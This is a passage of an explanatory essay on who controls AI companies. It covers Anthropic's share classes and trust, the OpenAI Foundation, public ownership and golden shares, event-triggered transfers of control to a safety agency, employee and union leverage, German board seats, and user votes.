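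Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also limit their argument to the transition. Once AI has replaced most labour, an automation tax has little left to correct, and a basic income paid out of profits becomes the main policy. Its recipients would then have no wages to live on if a government halved the payment, as Alaska's governor did in 2016.

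## Proposals to change who votes and decides in AI companies

A tax or a public fund can share the income from AI, but it doesn't change who decides which models to train, who may use them and when to withhold one. At the largest developers, company charters and share classes give a small number of people the right to make these decisions.

### Founders' votes at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before it sold shares to the public. The filing sets out five classes of stock.

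| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
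| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which implies that the seven together own roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2%, but the single Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes. The founders would therefore give up most of their income rights while keeping their residual control rights. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities.

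A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the matter. The share lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Until then, control becomes more concentrated as founders leave, because casting the share's 50.1% of the vote takes four of seven founders but only two of three.

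Meta gives its founder control in a more common way. Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, so in 2025 he had about 61% of the votes with less than 14% of the stock. He would lose control if he sold enough of his shares, since even a founder who owns all the ten-vote shares needs about 9% of a company's stock for half of the votes. An Anthropic founder can give away 98% of her shares and keep her say over Class F, so the seven founders could control general votes with about 0.2% of the company. Unlike Zuckerberg, who decides alone, they have to agree among themselves.

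Investors seem willing to accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Over their first three years, those with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with one class trailed by 2.4. This doesn't show that founder control raises returns, since founders of the most promising companies are best able to insist on keeping their votes.

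### What Anthropic's trust can decide

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, while the founders' votes elect only a minority. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. In October the trust had four trustees, with backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics, and a fifth seat was empty. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can replace the directors who oversee a model's release, but it cannot approve or forbid the release.

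The right to appoint directors has little effect if the trust doesn't use it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the company went public. The trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty since a director resigned in May. Its appointees therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and they would have lost a vote if the other three directors had opposed them, because the chief executive could break a tie.

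The charter then in force also required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust can stop company decisions. In practice it would probably have to act through its directors, and advance warning gives them time to object.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

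According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, when the founders' share eventually lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each elected for three years. An outsider who bought most of the Class A stock could not, in a single year, replace all the directors those shares elect, and the trust would still choose a majority of the board.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can decide

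The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's entire board and can remove its members. The foundation owned about 26% of the company when it restructured in October 2025, but its power over the board comes from a special class of stock called Class N. Anthropic's stock of the same name has no votes. An agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) describes charter terms that protect the foundation's rights, for example against an amendment that would give existing shares a vote on directors.

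Under the same agreement, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, calls this restriction the most important of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained.

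Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. If delaying an unsafe model would cost $10 billion, an Anthropic director may weigh that loss against the risk, but an OpenAI director may not. OpenAI's rule is stricter, but it applies only once somebody has classified the matter as one of safety or security. A new model clearly qualifies, while a contract that commits the company to release one every three months might be treated as ordinary business.

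The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to halt a model's release, so its authority is more direct than that of Anthropic's trust. But many of the same people oversee both the company and the foundation. For example, the OpenAI Foundation announced that the business executives David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. If the foundation wanted to dismiss the company's directors, it might have to persuade several of them to vote for their own dismissal. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a more independent position because he joined the foundation's board and its safety committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

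State officials also have a say because they negotiated OpenAI's restructuring. One expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement because the company's structure made it hard to go public at a good price. The officials could then protect the mission only if they were prepared to withhold consent.

### When a government should own the company

Public ownership would go further and give the government all the residual control rights. In 1997 Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked when a government should provide a service itself rather than pay a private company to do so. Their main example is prisons. Hart explains in his Nobel lecture that American contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene and health care in detail but leave gaps about the use of force and the quality of the guards. The company can therefore save money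 by hiring cheap, unqualified guards who may be unable to handle violence. A government that owns the prison can forbid this.

In the model, the damage comes from what managers spend their effort on. A private manager keeps all the money a shortcut saves and bears none of the harm to quality, so she puts too much effort into finding shortcuts. If she finds a way to improve quality, she has to negotiate a higher payment from the government and receives half of the value. A public manager needs the government's permission to use either kind of idea, and she gets a smaller share of the value because the government could use much of her idea without her.

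Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of effort spent on shortcuts saves 10, each unit spent on improvements adds 10, and the public manager receives a fifth of an idea's net value. As in the machine example, x units of either kind of effort cost x²/2.

| Harm done by each unit of shortcuts | Net value under private ownership | Net value under public ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.5 | 29.5 |
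| 8 | 7.5 | 18.7 |

If each unit spent on shortcuts does harm of 8, the private manager still spends 10 units on them. The shortcuts save 100 but do harm of 80 and take 50 in effort, for a net loss of 30. Her improvements are worth 37.5 after costs, which leaves a total of 7.5. The public manager hardly looks for shortcuts, but her improvements are worth only 18. Public ownership is better in this example if the harm per unit is above about 6.8.

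An AI developer could take shortcuts by testing a model less thoroughly or spending less on the security of its weights. A law can require a test, but it can't easily specify how hard staff must look for problems. If the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the harm could far exceed the savings. A private developer's incentive to improve safety may also be weaker than the contractor's incentive to improve quality in the prison model. A government that pays for a prison can offer more money for better guards, but most people an unsafe AI model might harm have no contract with the developer and can't offer it anything.

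Competition makes private ownership safer if customers notice poor quality and leave, which Hart thinks may work fairly well for schools and hospitals. AI customers notice wrong answers, but poor security around model weights may not affect them. Hart also considers non-profit ownership, which may reduce the temptation to lower quality to save money, though staff can still take the savings as higher salaries. OpenAI's employees own shares in the company that the foundation controls, so they can also gain from cutting costs.

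Hart cites evidence that private prisons are more violent than public ones, though such comparisons depend on whether the prisons hold similar inmates. He still thinks private companies should collect the garbage, and that they may be the better choice for halfway houses, where new ideas matter and violence is less of a problem.

Public ownership of AI companies may reduce innovation, which is a serious objection because safety also depends on new ideas. The public manager in the example does less harm but also makes fewer improvements, which could include better ways to test a model. This objection would weaken if AI systems did the research, since they would not need a share of the gains to keep working. A private owner would still be tempted to cut corners, because it would keep the savings.

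The other objection is that public ownership would give the most capable AI to the government, which makes the laws and commands the army, just as it came to depend less on its citizens. The prison model assumes that the government acts on behalf of society, and Hart and his co-authors use the same logic to argue that armies and police should be public.

A government can also acquire a veto without running the company. In 2025 the US government received a "golden share" in the steelmaker US Steel, which lets it block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could cover the sale of the company or the transfer of its model weights. The developer would keep most of its private incentive to innovate. But the list of decisions subject to veto would be an incomplete contract, and the company would keep control of any decision not listed.

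### Control that shifts when something happens

Control could instead move to a public body only in specified circumstances. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton developed the theory of such arrangements in 1992 for a company that needs an investor's money. The investor cares about profit, while the manager also enjoys running the company and has no savings to compensate the investor.

Suppose the company needs 85 to start and the investor receives everything it earns. Running it gives the manager satisfaction worth 30. Good and bad times are equally likely. In good times, the company earns 100 if it continues and 110 if it sells its assets. In bad times, it earns 20 if it continues and 80 if it sells. Counting the manager's satisfaction, it should continue in good times and sell in bad ones.

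| Who decides | Investor's average return | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| The manager, always | 67.5 | The investor refuses to fund it |
| The investor, always | 95 | 95 |
| The manager in good times, the investor in bad times | 90 | 105 |

An investor with full control sells even in good times, because he gains 10 by selling and the manager can't pay him to continue. If the manager has full control, the investor has to pay her 45 to sell in bad times. His average return then falls below 85, so he doesn't invest. Giving the manager control in good times and the investor control in bad times avoids both problems.

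Kaplan and Strömberg's study of 213 venture capital investments in 119 young companies found many contracts of this kind. Control often moves because a measurable event has occurred, even if nobody has broken a promise. The contracts show that sophisticated investors find such terms workable, at least when the event is defined by a figure in the accounts.

The theory suggests giving the public control when a company's decision could do more harm than the company could pay for. KSL reports that Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but even selling the entire company at that price would not cover a catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage. The rule sketched in the table would transfer only certain decisions to a public safety agency.

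| Event | Who would verify it | What the agency could decide | When control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help | Two independent testing organisations | Whether to release the model and to whom | When safeguards pass a new test |
| Someone steals the weights of a dangerous model | Security investigators with access to the developer's records | Security measures, and whether the company may train a more capable model | When an inspection finds the weaknesses repaired |
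| A developer refuses a required test | The agency, subject to a rapid appeal in court | Whether the untested model may run at all | When the test is complete |

Verification would be harder than in venture capital. Investors can check a company's earnings in audited accounts, but an AI developer knows far more about its models than outsiders do. It can also avoid discovering a dangerous ability by not testing for it, so the rule has to treat a refusal to test as an event that triggers it. The testers would also need access to the model before release and income that the developer cannot cut off.

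Tests will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of the transfers would be mistakes. If a second test with the same error rates had to confirm the result, about 16 dangerous models and two or three safe ones would still be flagged. This assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which is unlikely if both use the same methods. The agency could impose a short pause after the first result and take over the decision only after the second.

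OpenAI and Microsoft have already had to decide who verifies an event that changes their rights. Some of Microsoft's rights were due to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, and at first OpenAI's board could decide when that had happened. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. With billions of dollars at stake, neither company would want the other to make that judgment. They have since revised their partnership again.

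Commercial events are easier to write into a contract. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Such terms may push a developer to release faster, because missing a target would cost it money. A public rule would have to counter that pressure.

An agency might also want to keep its new powers, so each transfer should expire unless the agency can show a court that the danger remains. Keeping the list of transferred decisions short would also help, because an agency with control over prices or hiring could use a safety alarm to run the whole company.

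### Employees who can leave

Employees have controlled at least one important decision at an AI company without any formal right to do so. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft. They could take their skills with them, like the executives who followed Maurice Saatchi. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

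That power depends on the company needing its employees. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. If the plan succeeds, employees' threats to resign will matter less than they did at OpenAI in 2023, and the employees will have helped build the systems that weaken their position.

Formal votes could last longer. Anthropic's Class E gives employees a vote on specified protections. In September, before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. But employees can lose a vote tied to their job when they lose the job. If the workforce shrank from several thousand people to fifty, management would have chosen everyone who still held an employee vote.

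Employees can keep ordinary shares after they leave a company, so employee ownership could survive automation better than employee votes. However, it doesn't always give workers control. Many American companies have employee share ownership plans, but if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, a trustee usually votes the shares, and workers vote directly only on major changes such as a merger. Employee ownership also covers only people who work at the company. If an AI developer's staff owned all of it, a café manager who lost her job to its model would still have no vote.

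### Employees on German boards

German law gives employees board seats whether or not they own shares. They elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers, in companies with more than 500 employees, and half of it in those with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, the shareholders' side can normally choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie, so employees cannot block a decision even with half of the seats.

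A German reform in August 1994 made it possible to study the effects of giving employees board seats. Until then, most German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats, however small the company was. The reform exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep the seats. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. It used limited liability companies, whose rules stayed the same, to account for other differences between older and younger firms.

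The study found that companies with employee representatives had more capital, both in total and per worker, and outsourced less of their work. Under a simple hold-up argument, they would be expected to have less capital, because owners invest less when workers have the power to demand part of the return. The companies did not pay higher wages for comparable workers, and the study found no clear effect on profits. The representatives may have used their influence to argue for investment that would keep production in the company, or regular contact may have built trust between owners and workers.

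Equal representation in large companies may have different effects. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid's *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004) found that the stock market valued companies with equal representation about 31% lower than companies where employees held a third of the seats. But equal representation applies to companies with more than 2,000 employees, so some of the gap may be due to size or other differences. The reform provides a cleaner comparison, but little evidence about companies where workers hold half the seats.

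So board seats appear to give workers a voice in investment without doing much for their pay, even while companies still need them. The seats would also disappear as AI replaced people, because the law bases them on the number of employees. If a German company cut its workforce from 2,400 to 1,900, the workers' share of seats would fall from half to a third, and at 450 employees most companies would have no worker seats. An AI company with 300 employees and a trillion-dollar valuation could have too few employees from the start to be required to give them any seats.

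### Bargaining over data

Workers could also bargain over the records used to train an AI to do their jobs. In the machine example, a worker who owned the copy of her know-how was paid as much as before, because the machine's owner needed her consent to use it. A single worker can rarely achieve this. Suppose 100 people do the same job and a copy of their skill would be worth $1 million to their employer. If records from any ten of them are enough to train the AI, the employer can approach the ten who ask for the least, so each person's consent is worth very little. If a union can refuse on behalf of all 100 and splits the gain equally with the employer, it receives $500,000, or $5,000 per worker.

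Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their new contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating AI-written text as source material in ways that would reduce a writer's pay or credit. The union did not win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts, but it reserved the right to challenge the practice. Film actors, who also struck that year, won rules requiring consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. Both groups had leverage because the studios could not make new films without them.

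A one-off payment for data gives workers no control afterwards. A licence that expires would work better, because the employer would have to negotiate again to keep using the copy. This would help only while the employer had no equally good AI trained on something else. In the machine example, the union controls the copy f but not R, what the owner could earn with an independent AI. Once R is high enough, withdrawing all the members' records would not affect production.

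### Votes for users

Users outnumber a company's employees, and the money they spend as customers could give them leverage even if their work does not. Facebook, now Meta, once let users vote on changes to its policies, but a result was binding only if 30% of all users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on proposed changes that included ending these votes, and 88% were opposed. Turnout was less than 0.1% of the roughly one billion users, so Facebook adopted the changes.

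A smaller group of users chosen by lot could study a question properly without needing a huge turnout. It could decide, for example, what an AI assistant may do with private messages. But the company would still choose which questions to ask unless a law or its charter reserved some for the group. Users who disliked the outcome could spend their money on another company's product only if they had an income and a good alternative.

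### Which rights would last?

The proposals differ in who gets a say, what it covers and whether it depends on people's work.

| Proposal | Who gains a say | Over what | If companies no longer need workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or foundation | Trustees or foundation directors | Who sits on the board; at OpenAI, also a veto over releases | Continues unless those who can change the charter end it |
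| Public ownership | The government | Everything the law leaves open | Continues, but citizens may lose influence over the government |
| Golden share | The government | A veto over listed decisions | The same |
| Event-dependent control | A public agency | A veto over listed decisions after a verified event | Continues if the agency can still verify events and enforce its orders |
| Employee ownership | Employees, and former employees who keep their shares | Shareholder votes | Continues, but for a fixed group of people |
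| German board seats | Current employees | Up to half of the board, without a veto | Shrinks with the workforce |
| Bargaining over data | A union | A veto over the use of its members' records | Ends when the records are no longer needed |
| User votes | Users | Questions that the company or the law puts to them | Depends on their spending and on competition |

The less a right depends on labour, the more it relies on someone to enforce it. Workers can stop production by going on strike, without a court order. A trust can sue if a company ignores its vote, and an agency can send inspectors, but both need courts and police who will act against one of the richest companies in the world.

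Workers could use that leverage now to obtain rights that will outlast it. Germany, for instance, could amend its law so that workers keep their board seats when a company replaces employees with AI. Former employees could elect the representatives at first, and the public could take over the voting as they died. The law would have to define when AI had replaced an employee, and companies that never had many employees would need a different threshold, such as one based on revenue or computing power.
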